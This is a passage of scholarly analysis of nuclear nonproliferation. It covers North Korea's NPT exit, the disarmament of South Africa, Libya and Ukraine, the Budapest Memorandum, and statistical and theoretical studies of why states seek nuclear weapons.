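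The more serious problem is that a state can leave with its nuclear material. North Korea's safeguards agreement lasted only as long as its membership, so the fuel rods that inspectors had watched for eight years were no longer under safeguards once it left. Three months' notice is also very little warning, because a state with used fuel could turn the plutonium in it into bomb parts in that time.

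Some governments have proposed that safeguards should continue after a state withdraws, or that the state should have to return what it bought as a member. Such rules would make it easier to justify sanctions, but they would not have put inspectors back into Yongbyon, since North Korea refused when the Security Council ordered it to return to the treaty in 2006.

Because North Korea had been a member, other governments had warning from the 1992 samples fourteen years before its first test, and they used it to negotiate the freeze. Its exit has not started a rush of withdrawals. South Korea and Japan are still members without nuclear weapons, and Ahn repeated in August that South Korea has no plan to build any. But Iranian politicians who want to leave the treaty can point out that no one has attacked North Korea since it left, while the United States and Israel have bombed Iran, which is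 still a member, in two successive years. That comparison leaves out North Korea's ability to shell Seoul, which it had before it had a bomb.

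## South Africa, Libya and Ukraine: weapons and programmes given up

North Korean and Iranian officials who refuse to disarm often point to what happened to states that did. Specialists use the term "rollback" for giving up nuclear weapons or a programme to build them. The three best-known cases differ in what each state gave up. South Africa had built six bombs and controlled them. Libya had bought parts for an enrichment plant that it never managed to run. Ukraine had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory but could not fire them.

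### South Africa's six bombs

The United States helped start South Africa's nuclear programme by supplying a research reactor and training its scientists. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) reports the South African account of what came next. The government approved work on a "peaceful" nuclear explosive in 1974. It turned to weapons after Portugal withdrew from Angola and Mozambique and Cuban troops arrived in Angola with Soviet backing. In August 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union discovered South Africa preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert and together pressed it to stop. A UN arms embargo followed that November.

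The United States also stopped supplying reactor fuel, and a 1978 law blocked fuel for South Africa's new power station even though the station was under IAEA safeguards. South Africa then built its own fuel plants at great expense, which left the United States with little more to withhold.

South Africa finished its first device in November 1979 and had six a decade later, with a seventh incomplete. The devices used the gun-type design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. This design wastes uranium, needing roughly 55 kg per bomb (about two significant quantities), but it is so simple that the builder can be fairly confident, without a test, that it will work.

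The plan for using the bombs had three stages. South Africa would first neither confirm nor deny having them. If it faced a military threat it couldn't handle, it would privately tell Western governments about the bombs, hoping they would step in. If they didn't, it would test a bomb openly. Staying out of the NPT was part of the first stage. In a secret memorandum to Washington in 1981, South Africa explained that signing would "set the minds of its would-be attackers at rest".

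South Africa came closest to using the plan in 1988, when Cuban forces advanced towards Namibia, which South Africa then controlled. Workers reopened one of the Kalahari test shafts and put up a shed over it. Renfrew Christie, a South African academic, later suggested that this threat of a test had helped get the Cubans out of Angola, the only diplomatic success anyone has credited to the South African bomb. But Pabian shows that the shed went up a month or two after the ceasefire of 5 August, so the bomb was probably not responsible. The work was more likely a precaution in case the peace failed.

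### Why de Klerk dismantled them

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. He ordered the dismantling in February 1990, the same month he lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule.

The simplest explanation for South Africa's disarmament is that the threat had gone. Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to leave Angola, and the Soviet Union was in retreat. A second explanation is that the government wanted to end its isolation. De Klerk called the bombs "an obstacle to the development of South Africa's international relations". The third, which the government never officially admitted, is that white leaders did not want the ANC, or extremists of any colour, to inherit a nuclear arsenal.

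Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews with nuclear policymakers to compare three theories. The security theory fits the timing, but the threat was always remote, nuclear weapons were of limited use against it, and the confusion over what the bombs were for is hard to reconcile with a calculated response to danger. A theory based on the influence of the nuclear scientists and the arms industry explains some of the programme's momentum, since secrecy kept their critics out, but it explains the main decisions poorly because politicians made them. The third theory, that outside pressure works on governments that care about trade and foreign approval, also fits. Liberman finds partial support for all three and warns that their predictions overlap too much for this case to decide between them.

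That seems right, because everything changed at once. The uranium offers a rough check on the inheritance theory, though. A government worried mainly about its successors would presumably have got rid of its weapons-grade uranium as well as its bombs, but de Klerk's kept the uranium. The ANC took over the stock in 1994, and South Africa still has between 100 and 1,000 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa*. Uranium under inspection is much less alarming than a finished bomb, so the fear may well have been real. It probably explains the hurry and secrecy better than it explains the decision to disarm.

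### Checking a programme that no longer existed

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 without mentioning the bombs, which the treaty did not require it to disclose. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state nuclear company, said later that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. IAEA inspectors arrived in November and soon grew suspicious, because the country had so much weapons-grade uranium metal. De Klerk publicly acknowledged the bombs on 24 March 1993.

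By then South Africa had destroyed most of the weapons and most of the records. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), by a former inspector who worked on the South African, Iraqi and Libyan cases, explains that the IAEA knew how to account for uranium but lacked the expertise to confirm how many bombs South Africa had built, deployed and dismantled. A handful of specialists did that with South African help. Kelley's first lesson is that nobody should destroy the evidence before inspectors have analysed it.

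Even the uranium was difficult. Inspectors had to work out how much a plant had made over many years, mainly from its records and its waste. Take a plant that has made 400 kg of uranium at 90 per cent. At the ratio in the earlier enrichment example, it leaves about 87 tonnes of waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235. If inspectors misjudge that percentage by only 0.03 of a point, their estimate of the uranium-235 in the product is wrong by

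87,000 kg × 0.0003 ≈ 26 kg

which is a whole significant quantity. An honest government can't remove this uncertainty, but it can open its old logbooks and let inspectors question the staff. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that after the IAEA's 1993 report its inspectors were still checking whether South Africa had declared all its low-enriched uranium.

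Other governments trusted South Africa enough to let it keep its highly enriched uranium under ordinary safeguards. They trusted Libya less, and the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas.

### What Libya had

Gaddafi's government tried to buy a finished bomb from China in 1970, a few months after he took power. When that failed, it spent three decades looking for other ways to get one. The Libyan half of *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013), by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, describes a programme whose direction depended on what sellers offered. In 1984 Libya turned down an offer of enrichment technology from A. Q. Khan because it didn't think it could use the technology. A European expert hired to build centrifuges left in the early 1990s, reportedly without getting any to work.

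In 1997 Libya ordered the 10,000-centrifuge plant from Khan's network, for between $100 million and $200 million. It received a bomb design a few years later. According to IAEA inspectors, Libya was still three or four years from starting the plant in late 2003, did not have the people to run it, and had done no work on the weapon. An American commission called the country "an inept bungler". However, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the programme both told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been about five years from a bomb, which she considers unrealistic. If Libya's leaders believed that estimate, they thought they were giving up something valuable.

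Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) reported that the country had opened ten undisclosed nuclear sites to inspectors, and praised the case as a model for changing a regime's behaviour without replacing it.

### Four explanations for Libya's decision

Vice President Dick Cheney credited the Iraq war for Libya's decision, pointing out that the announcement came days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Martin Indyk, who had led secret talks with Libya under President Clinton, said that Libya had offered to give up its weapons programmes at the first meeting in May 1999, nearly four years before the invasion.

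Both accounts are incomplete. Libya kept buying after its 1999 offer. It received two advanced centrifuges in September 2000, later obtained the bomb design, and tested centrifuges in 2002. It therefore seems to have been hedging, by making the offer while continuing the weapons programme. Libya had already raised its weapons programmes with the British and Americans in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, so Saddam's capture cannot have started the process.

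Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, accept that the Iraq war had some effect on Libya's decision but doubt it was the most important cause. Sanctions had done more to change what Libya wanted. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, and suspended them in 1999 when Libya handed over two suspects. Separate American sanctions continued, and they hurt because Libya's oil industry ran on American equipment. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for parts. Gaddafi also faced coup attempts and an Islamist revolt, and by 1998 he had sided with the officials who wanted foreign investment.

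The secret talks turned that interest into a deal. Each Libyan concession brought a specific reward, and at every stage the Libyans asked for reassurance that the United States wanted to change Libya's policy, not its government. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the coercion of Libya, argues that no threat could work while Washington was demanding Gaddafi's removal, because he had nothing to gain by complying. British officials thought this reassurance so important that they got the White House to keep John Bolton, an American official who favoured regime change, off the negotiating team.

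The interception of the *BBC China* in October 2003 probably determined when Libya let inspectors in. Until then, the Libyans had spoken only in general terms about admitting experts. Soon after the United States and its partners seized the ship's cargo of centrifuge parts, American and British teams were inspecting Libyan laboratories.

On this evidence, sanctions gave Gaddafi the motive to give up the programme, and the talks gave him a way to do it that he thought he would survive. The war and the seized ship made it harder for him to keep hedging. Repeating this result elsewhere would require most of these conditions together, plus a programme as weak as Libya's. If a finished bomb is worth 10 to a government, as in the earlier examples, a programme with a one-in-ten chance of producing one is worth only 1, and modest sanctions relief is enough to persuade the government to give it up.

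### Libyan complaints before 2011

Libya wanted a guarantee that its regime would survive but didn't get one, though American and British negotiators hinted at arms sales. When Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, many already regretted the deal, as she recounts in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. The economic benefits were smaller than they had hoped, and they felt humiliated by the suggestion that they had agreed to it out of fear of sharing Saddam's fate.

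Gaddafi also complained in public. In late 2009 his government refused to let a Russian plane land to collect 5.2 kg of enriched uranium, and left the material in its transport casks. He was apparently angry that New York had not let him pitch his tent outside the UN.

Saif al-Islam Gaddafi said that one of his father's biggest worries in 2003 was that the West might one day back a popular uprising against him. In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing Libyan forces to protect a rebellion, under a Security Council mandate to defend civilians. Rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi that October.

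The 2003 deal did not necessarily lead to Gaddafi's death. Without it, Libya would still have had no bomb in 2011. It would have remained under American sanctions, with a plant it might never have got working and Western intelligence closely following its purchases. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 in similar circumstances. Still, the deal depended on reassurances about regime change, and Western governments then helped to overthrow the regime. Other governments could reasonably conclude that such reassurances last only as long as the political conditions behind them.

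### Ukraine's inherited warheads

The Soviet Union's breakup in December 1991 left strategic nuclear weapons in four of the new countries. Ukraine had 1,240 warheads on missiles (130 missiles with six each and 46 with ten) and some 650 for bombers. Kazakhstan had about 1,400 strategic warheads and Belarus about 80. Ukraine had also held thousands of shorter-range weapons, but Russia removed the last of them by May 1992.

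These figures are why people often say that Ukraine gave up the world's third-largest arsenal. Ukraine did have that many warheads on its soil, and in 1992 it put the troops who looked after the warheads under its own defence ministry. But Moscow controlled the launch codes and the chain of command. The missiles were also designed to reach the United States, so they were poorly suited to deterring a neighbour.

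Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), a history of the Soviet weapons left outside Russia, examines what Ukraine could have done with them. Ukraine could have tried to replace the Russian controls with its own. It had good engineers and a factory that built the larger missiles, so this was probably possible in time. But it had no plant for enriching uranium, reprocessing fuel or making warheads, and Soviet warheads needed regular servicing. Some members of parliament wanted to keep only the 46 missiles built in Ukraine, which would have faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Ukraine would have had to do all this with a collapsing economy, against the joint opposition of Russia and the United States, while still seeking acceptance as a new state.

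The other option was to disarm in return for compensation. In its 1990 declaration of sovereignty, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, Ukraine had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In Budjeryn's account, its leaders claimed to own the warheads mainly to bargain over them. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia. In return it got fuel for its power stations, to make up for the uranium in the warheads, and American money for dismantling the missiles. The last warhead left Ukraine in June 1996.

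Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons they had inherited with less argument than Ukraine. In 1994 the United States also bought about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and secretly flew it out, in an operation Kelley describes. The uranium amounted to about twenty significant quantities and, unlike the missiles, was not protected by Russian codes, so it was arguably the more immediate danger.

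The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because Russia might one day try to reconquer it and nobody else would fight to prevent that. Both predictions were largely right. His argument is weaker on how Ukraine would have got through the years before it had a working deterrent, when Russia would have had the strongest reason to attack and Western governments would have had the least reason to help.

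### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

On 5 December 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States and the British prime minister signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession* (1994), usually known as the Budapest Memorandum. Belarus and Kazakhstan got similar documents. Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
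- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
- refrain from economic coercion;
- seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffered aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state.

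All four governments agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

The English text uses "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use the word for "guarantees", and all three versions are equally valid. American officials insisted on the weaker English word because a guarantee was what NATO allies had. No version obliges anyone to defend Ukraine, so the difference in wording matters less than it may seem. The signatories promised not to attack Ukraine and to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

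Euromaidan Press (2014) pointed out that the promises mostly repeated commitments in the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The valuable part for Ukraine in 1994 was Russia's unconditional acceptance of Ukrainian borders.

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the consultations, but the Russian foreign minister did not take part. That October Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN, almost twenty years after signing it. Russian officials have since argued that their only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which the first three promises contradict. On 19 February 2022, five days before Russia invaded, President Volodymyr Zelensky called for consultations again and said that, if they failed, Ukraine would be entitled to doubt everything agreed in 1994.

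### What other governments say they learned

On 21 March 2011, two days after the bombing of Libya began, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, compared Gaddafi to a child who had handed over his equipment for a piece of chocolate. The next day, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression". Five years later, its state news agency said Iraq and Libya had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes, as the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* recounts. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam agreed, telling Russian television that his family's experience was a good lesson for anybody.

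These statements are poor evidence that Libya's fate caused anyone to build a bomb. North Korea had already tested two bombs by March 2011. Khamenei accepted strict limits on Iran's programme in 2015, four years after mocking Gaddafi for a similar concession. Both governments used Libya's example to defend policies they already had.

There is better evidence that it has made negotiation harder. In April 2018 Bolton, by then President Trump's national security adviser, said he had the "Libya model" in mind for North Korea. He meant the quick removal of equipment in 2003 and 2004, but the North Koreans took it as a reference to 2011. They threatened to pull out of the planned summit, and Trump briefly cancelled it. Braut-Hegghammer expects governments with advanced programmes to prefer deals that let them keep the option of restarting, and North Korea has sought such deals since 1994.

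South Africa rarely comes up in these arguments, although it is the only one of the three that gave up bombs it had made and could have used. Its ANC governments have supported the treaties banning nuclear tests and nuclear weapons, and there is little sign that they regret the decision. Nobody has attacked South Africa or Kazakhstan, or Sweden, Brazil and Argentina, which stopped before building a weapon. The claim that states which disarm regret it depends on picking out Libya, Iraq and Ukraine.

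### Whether the war in Ukraine spreads the bomb

Many people saw Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as the strongest case since the Cold War for a country to have its own nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said the invasion sent "the worst possible message". Michael O'Hanlon and Bruce Riedel of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested that Kennedy's forecast of twenty-five nuclear-armed states might yet come true.

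Brewer, Miller and Volpe (2022), in *Ukraine Won't Ignite a Nuclear Scramble*, disagreed. Nuclear-armed states have threatened weaker ones before. West Germany feared a Soviet invasion and Taiwan a Chinese one, and both considered building a bomb but gave up the idea. Brewer and colleagues also found no evidence that the fall of Saddam or Gaddafi led any other country to seek nuclear weapons. They thought the war in Ukraine might even help nonproliferation, because it made American protection more attractive and Russian reactors less so.

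For the first two years, events supported their view. Finland and Sweden responded to the invasion by joining NATO rather than seeking nuclear weapons. Sweden had seriously considered building a bomb in the early 1960s, so its choice is a fairly good test of that view.

However, the precedents are less reassuring than they look, because West Germany and Taiwan calmed down partly under heavy pressure from the United States. Brewer and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that some allies already doubted American commitments, and those doubts have grown a great deal since. The Polish, German and South Korean debates of 2025 and 2026 are mostly about whether the United States would defend them, with Ukraine as the example of what happens to a country it hasn't promised to defend.

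No state is known to have started a weapons programme because of the war. After nearly five years, that is some evidence that none has, but governments can hide such decisions for a long time, as South Korea and Libya did.

Ukraine seems to have the best reason of all to want a bomb. In October 2024 Zelensky said he had told Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO, then said within hours that Ukraine was not seeking nuclear weapons. The following month *The Times* reported on a Ukrainian think-tank paper which argued that the country could make a crude plutonium bomb within months from its used reactor fuel. The foreign ministry denied any such plan. The paper's estimate of months looks very optimistic, since Ukraine has no reprocessing plant, its reactors are under IAEA inspection, and Russian missiles could reach any plant it tried to build.

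In December 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry called the Budapest Memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness in strategic security decision-making" and concluded that Ukraine should be in NATO. A year later, in talks on ending the war, Zelensky said the United States had offered 15-year security guarantees. He asked for up to 50 years, and for a vote in Congress, since Congress never voted on the 1994 memorandum.

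## Why states seek nuclear weapons: testing supply and demand

Supply-side explanations of proliferation emphasize what states are able to build, and demand-side explanations emphasize what their governments want. Ukraine has a strong motive to build a nuclear weapon but no plant to make the material for one, while Japan has had enrichment and reprocessing plants for decades and has never built a bomb. Export controls mostly restrict supply and security guarantees mostly reduce demand, so scholars who disagree about the causes of proliferation usually also disagree about which parts of the regime have limited it.

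### Reasons to want a bomb

The demand-side debate still centers on three models that Sagan proposed in the 1990s in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*. In the security model, a state wants the bomb to deter an enemy. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians push for the bomb because it would bring them money or influence. In the norms model, governments care whether having the bomb would make their country look modern and important or like an outlaw.

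Testing each model requires different evidence. If security is the cause, programmes should start soon after a threat appears and stop when the threat passes or another state offers protection. Taiwan, which began work after China's first test, fits this well. But almost any government can point to a threat, so the model also has to explain why some countries held back. Miller lists Finland, Japan, Cuba and both Germanys among the states that had nuclear power programmes and dangerous surroundings but did not actively pursue a bomb, though this is doubtful for West Germany.

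If domestic politics is the cause, policy should change when the government does, even if the threat stays the same. Australia's interest in a bomb, for example, ended when the Labor Party came to power. The best evidence for norms is a government that pays for a weapon with little military use, or gives one up to be accepted by other states. India's 1974 test may be an example, because American analysts had expected a test to bring India more status than security.

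Most cases contain some evidence for all three models. Sagan concluded that none is dominant, and *Why Do States Build*, a paper from the US Air University, treats them as pressures that act on a state at once. Combining the models is sensible, but a theory with three causes of unknown strength can fit almost any history.

Two later theories make predictions that evidence could more easily disprove. One is Etel Solingen's, summarised in *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), in which a state's nuclear choices depend on who governs it. Coalitions that want exports and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons because a weapons programme would endanger both. Nationalist coalitions that want a closed economy have less to lose from a programme and more voters or military officers who would welcome one. Libya fits the theory, since Gaddafi had sided with the officials who wanted foreign investment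 before he gave up his programme. But an open economy is a reason for restraint only if trading partners would punish a programme, so Solingen's theory of demand depends on something like the sanctions whose deterrent effect Miller studied.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans argues that the leaders who seek a bomb are "oppositional nationalists", who think their country is naturally at odds with an enemy and at least its equal. Their fear makes the bomb seem urgent, and their pride makes it seem achievable. "Sportsmanlike nationalists" are just as proud but don't see the rival as an enemy, so they may resent the treaty without wanting a weapon. Oppositional nationalists rarely lead states, which would explain why few states have the bomb. To test the theory fairly, a researcher has to classify leaders by what they said before they decided, because fear and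 pride are easy to find in someone already known to have built a bomb.

Leaders' statements about the bomb itself are less reliable. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with two quotations that summarise the security model well. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." But Brazil's navy was secretly developing centrifuges during his tenure. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said in 1974 that Pakistan would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms, but he had ordered a bomb two years earlier.

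### Whether ability matters more

Supply-side theorists answer that a government's wishes don't matter if it can't build a bomb. Kroenig studies "sensitive" assistance, meaning another state's help with weapon designs, weapons-grade material or fuel-cycle facilities (Wilson Center, *Book Discussion*). Such help lets a state copy a design that works and learn from people who have run the equipment. It can also make the programme cheaper and shorten the time in which other governments might stop it.

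Kroenig counts nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. Three of them received sensitive nuclear assistance: China from the Soviet Union, Israel from France, and Pakistan from China. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help in the 1960s, but both refused, and it never got beyond a basic civilian programme. Kroenig concludes that differences in states' ability to build nuclear weapons explain their spread better than differences in states' desire for them.

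The case evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, since six of the nine did without such help. Assistance also goes to governments that look for it, so it is partly a sign of demand. And it often doesn't produce a weapon. Brazil bought enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany, and Libya bought centrifuges from the Khan network, but neither built a bomb.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, extends the argument to civilian nuclear help. He finds that even training scientists or supplying research reactors makes a country more likely to pursue a bomb and eventually to get one, and he warns that no assistance is "proliferation-proof."

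Miller reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about nuclear power programmes. A state with power reactors has more trained people and possibly more plutonium, but foreign intelligence services watch it more closely, and it has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A state that wants a bomb may do better without a power programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq. It thought Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if it imported a large reactor, but Iraq was already working on enrichment.

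The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counts cooperation agreements and Miller counts reactors that a country is running or building. More than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are among the seven states that, according to Miller, pursued a bomb without a power programme. These five can therefore count both as evidence for Fuhrmann's finding and as evidence against the idea that power programmes are dangerous. The agreements may have given these countries useful training, or the countries may have signed them because they already wanted a bomb.

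### How many states could build one

The argument for demand often starts from the large number of states that could build a bomb but haven't. In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, Meyer (1984) built the first statistical model of which states went nuclear. He found that political and military motives mattered, and he found no sign that technical ability alone leads to a bomb. Meyer counted thirty-four states with the latent ability to make nuclear weapons in 1982. Richard Stoll later updated the figure to forty-eight for 1992, and Hymans used Stoll's data to argue that a "yawning gap" existed between potential and reality.

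*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) shows that these counts are badly flawed. Meyer had no direct measure of nuclear engineers or electronics specialists. He assumed a state had nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and electronics specialists if it made cars, or assembled them and made radios and televisions. Stoll assumed that any state could buy uranium. Neither measure accounts for whether a state can make fissile material.

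Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke used a similar index in *The Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007). Their data for 2001 rank Trinidad and Tobago as closer to a nuclear weapon than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a bomb in 2006. Egypt, with two research reactors, ranks above South Africa, which had built six bombs and still had the uranium from them. If far fewer than forty-eight states could make fissile material, there are fewer states whose lack of nuclear weapons has to be explained by a lack of desire, and controls on enrichment and reprocessing may have done more to prevent proliferation than the demand-side scholars allow.

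Sagan also objects to separating supply from demand at all. A nuclear establishment set up to produce electricity can become a lobby for a bomb, and a government that badly wants a bomb will look for suppliers.

### What the statistical studies measured

Most statistical studies treat each country in each year as one case, called a country-year. They compare the years in which a state took a step towards a bomb with those in which it didn't. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path into three stages, which many later studies adopted. A state explores nuclear weapons if it seriously considers building them. It pursues them if it takes an important step, such as a cabinet decision or work on technology that has no other use. It acquires them when it has a bomb or tests one.

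| Study | Period | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way | 1945–2000 | exploring, pursuing, acquiring | industrial capacity and military threats raise the chance, a powerful ally lowers it |
| Jo and Gartzke | from 1939 | having a programme, having weapons | latent capability goes with starting a programme |
| Kroenig | 1945–2000 | acquiring | sensitive assistance and industrial capacity raise the chance |
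| Fuhrmann | agreements signed 1950–2000 | pursuing, acquiring | civilian agreements raise the chance of both |
| Miller | 1954–2000 | pursuing | a power programme raises the odds 1.4 times (not statistically significant), industrial capacity 7.2 times |

Whether supply or demand looks more important depends partly on which outcome a study measures. Exploring nuclear weapons takes few resources, so it mostly reflects what governments want, while acquiring them also requires the ability to finish. Kroenig studied acquisition, where supply is bound to look important. A single cause can even have opposite effects at different stages. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) notes that study after study had found that a country's type of government had little or no effect on its decision to pursue a bomb. It argues that this is because the usual split between democracies and dictatorships hides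 personal dictatorships, which are especially likely to try. Hymans's work on failing programmes suggests that personal dictatorships are also bad at finishing. A study of acquisition alone could therefore find that personal rule makes no difference, because the two effects cancel out.

### Fifteen starts in six thousand country-years

Miller's data cover 6,198 country-years, but the percentages Miller reports imply that states started pursuing a bomb in only about fifteen of them, which leaves little to work with. Four of those starts were among the 780 country-years with a power reactor running or under construction, a rate of 0.51 per cent. The other eleven were among the 5,418 without one, a rate of 0.20 per cent. The rate was more than twice as high with a power programme, but a difference that large would come up by chance about one time in ten.

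But if a power programme counts only once a reactor is running, Argentina's is the only weapons programme that began in a country with one, and the rate falls to 0.17 per cent, below that of countries without a reactor. The apparent effect also depends heavily on Iran, which began its weapons programme after construction of its power reactor had stopped. Without Iran, the effect is far from statistically significant. Most of it disappears anyway once Miller allows for wealth and industry. In seven of his nine main models, states with power programmes were slightly less likely to pursue a bomb, though none of the nine results was statistically significant.

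Acquisition is rarer still. By this coding, seventeen states have pursued a bomb since 1954. Four of the nine with power programmes got one (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without (38 per cent). North Korea is counted as having no power programme, although foreign contractors had briefly begun building power reactors there under the Agreed Framework. Counting it as having one changes the rates to 50 and 29 per cent, so the size of the difference depends heavily on how one debatable case is coded.

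By 2016 researchers had published more than thirty statistically significant predictors of proliferation. Mark Bell tested them in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016). He reran the models with many different combinations of variables to see which effects survived. He also fitted models to part of the data and used them to predict the rest, and used machine learning to search for more complicated patterns. Some variables did better than others at fitting the data used to build the models, but none consistently explained or predicted proliferation.

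The causes could still be real despite Bell's result, because a real cause can be nearly useless for predicting a rare event. The average chance of a start in Miller's data is about 0.24 per cent a year. If a threat multiplied that by ten, the effect would be enormous, but a country facing the threat would still have a 97.6 per cent chance of not starting in any given year. With so few events, though, a false cause can also look convincing, and thirty significant predictors are far too many for so few starts.

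The causes of proliferation may also have changed over time. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that most studies treat 1945 and 2010 alike, although nuclear technology became easier to get and the nonproliferation regime was created between those years. Kaplow proposes training models on a moving window of years, which is a good idea but leaves even fewer cases in each window.

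### Whether the treaty made a difference

Researchers have tested the NPT's effect in the same way, with conflicting results. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that six of thirteen earlier studies found less proliferation among treaty members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

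Even a strong relationship between joining the treaty and not starting a weapons programme would prove little, because states choose whether to join. Suppose there are a hundred states and the treaty has no effect. Eighty have little interest in a bomb and a 1 per cent chance of starting a programme over some period, while the other twenty are keen and have a 30 per cent chance. If most of the uninterested states join and most of the keen ones don't, members will probably start programmes at a lower rate than non-members, even though joining changes no state's chance of starting one.

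| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterested states | 76 | 4 |
| Keen states | 4 | 16 |
| Expected programmes | about 2 | about 5 |
| Share of states with a programme | 2.5% | 24% |

The treaty appears to cut the risk by nine-tenths even though it has no effect. Sceptics such as Richard Betts think something like this happened with the NPT, and that the treaty resulted from states' restraint rather than causing it.

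Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances. They then paired country-years that were similar on this and other measures but differed in treaty membership. In the imaginary example, they would compare the four keen members with the sixteen keen non-members, and the false effect would disappear.

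The effect remained in the real data. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate the annual probability of pursuing a bomb at 6.65 per cent for states outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent for those inside it, a nearly sixfold difference. Both figures are well above the rate in Miller's data, which count only the year a programme starts and cover a different sample, so the ratio is more informative than the levels.

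CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that the question can be answered at all. Pairing works only if the researcher can see how much each government wants a bomb, and a government that secretly wants one has strong reason to hide it. A country appears in the data as a member whether it never wanted a bomb, joined because its allies forced it to, or joined under one leader and regretted it under the next. Economists call such problems "fundamentally unidentified questions" because no amount of data of this kind would settle them. Researchers also can't assign treaty membership at random or rerun the Cold War without the NPT.

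Fuhrmann and Lupu's best reply is a calculation showing that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. This is less reassuring here than it would be in many fields, because the obvious hidden factor is how much a government wants the bomb. That probably affects both its decision to join the treaty and its later behaviour more than anything the researchers could measure. Their study gives good reason to think that the treaty had some effect, but does not reliably show that it cut the risk to a sixth.

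Particular cases also suggest that the treaty matters. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* argues that other governments can use the treaty's inspections to decide when to impose sanctions or use force. In 1992, for example, inspection samples exposed North Korea's false declaration. Membership may also give power station operators a reason to oppose a weapons programme, since they could lose their fuel supply. Both mechanisms make a secret programme riskier for an undecided government, but neither would stop one that is willing to accept almost any consequence to get a bomb.

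### Where supply and demand meet

The two kinds of explanation fit together once the question is whether a government thinks a bomb is worth the trouble. With *z*, *c* and *d* again as the bomb's value, its cost and the penalty, let *s* be the chance that the programme ends in a bomb. The state starts a programme if

*s* × *z* > *c* + *d*

Guarantees lower *z* and sanctions raise *d*. Export controls raise *c* and, by slowing the programme, they also lower *s*.

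Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a coup, a war or a deal ends a weapons programme. A programme that takes seven years, about the average for those begun before 1970 in Hymans's list, then has a 70 per cent chance of finishing, while one that takes seventeen, the average for the later successes, has a 42 per cent chance. With *c* at 4 and *d* at 2, as in the earlier examples, the state needs an expected gain above 6.

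| Value of the bomb (*z*) | Expected gain, seven-year programme | Expected gain, seventeen-year programme | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | never starts |
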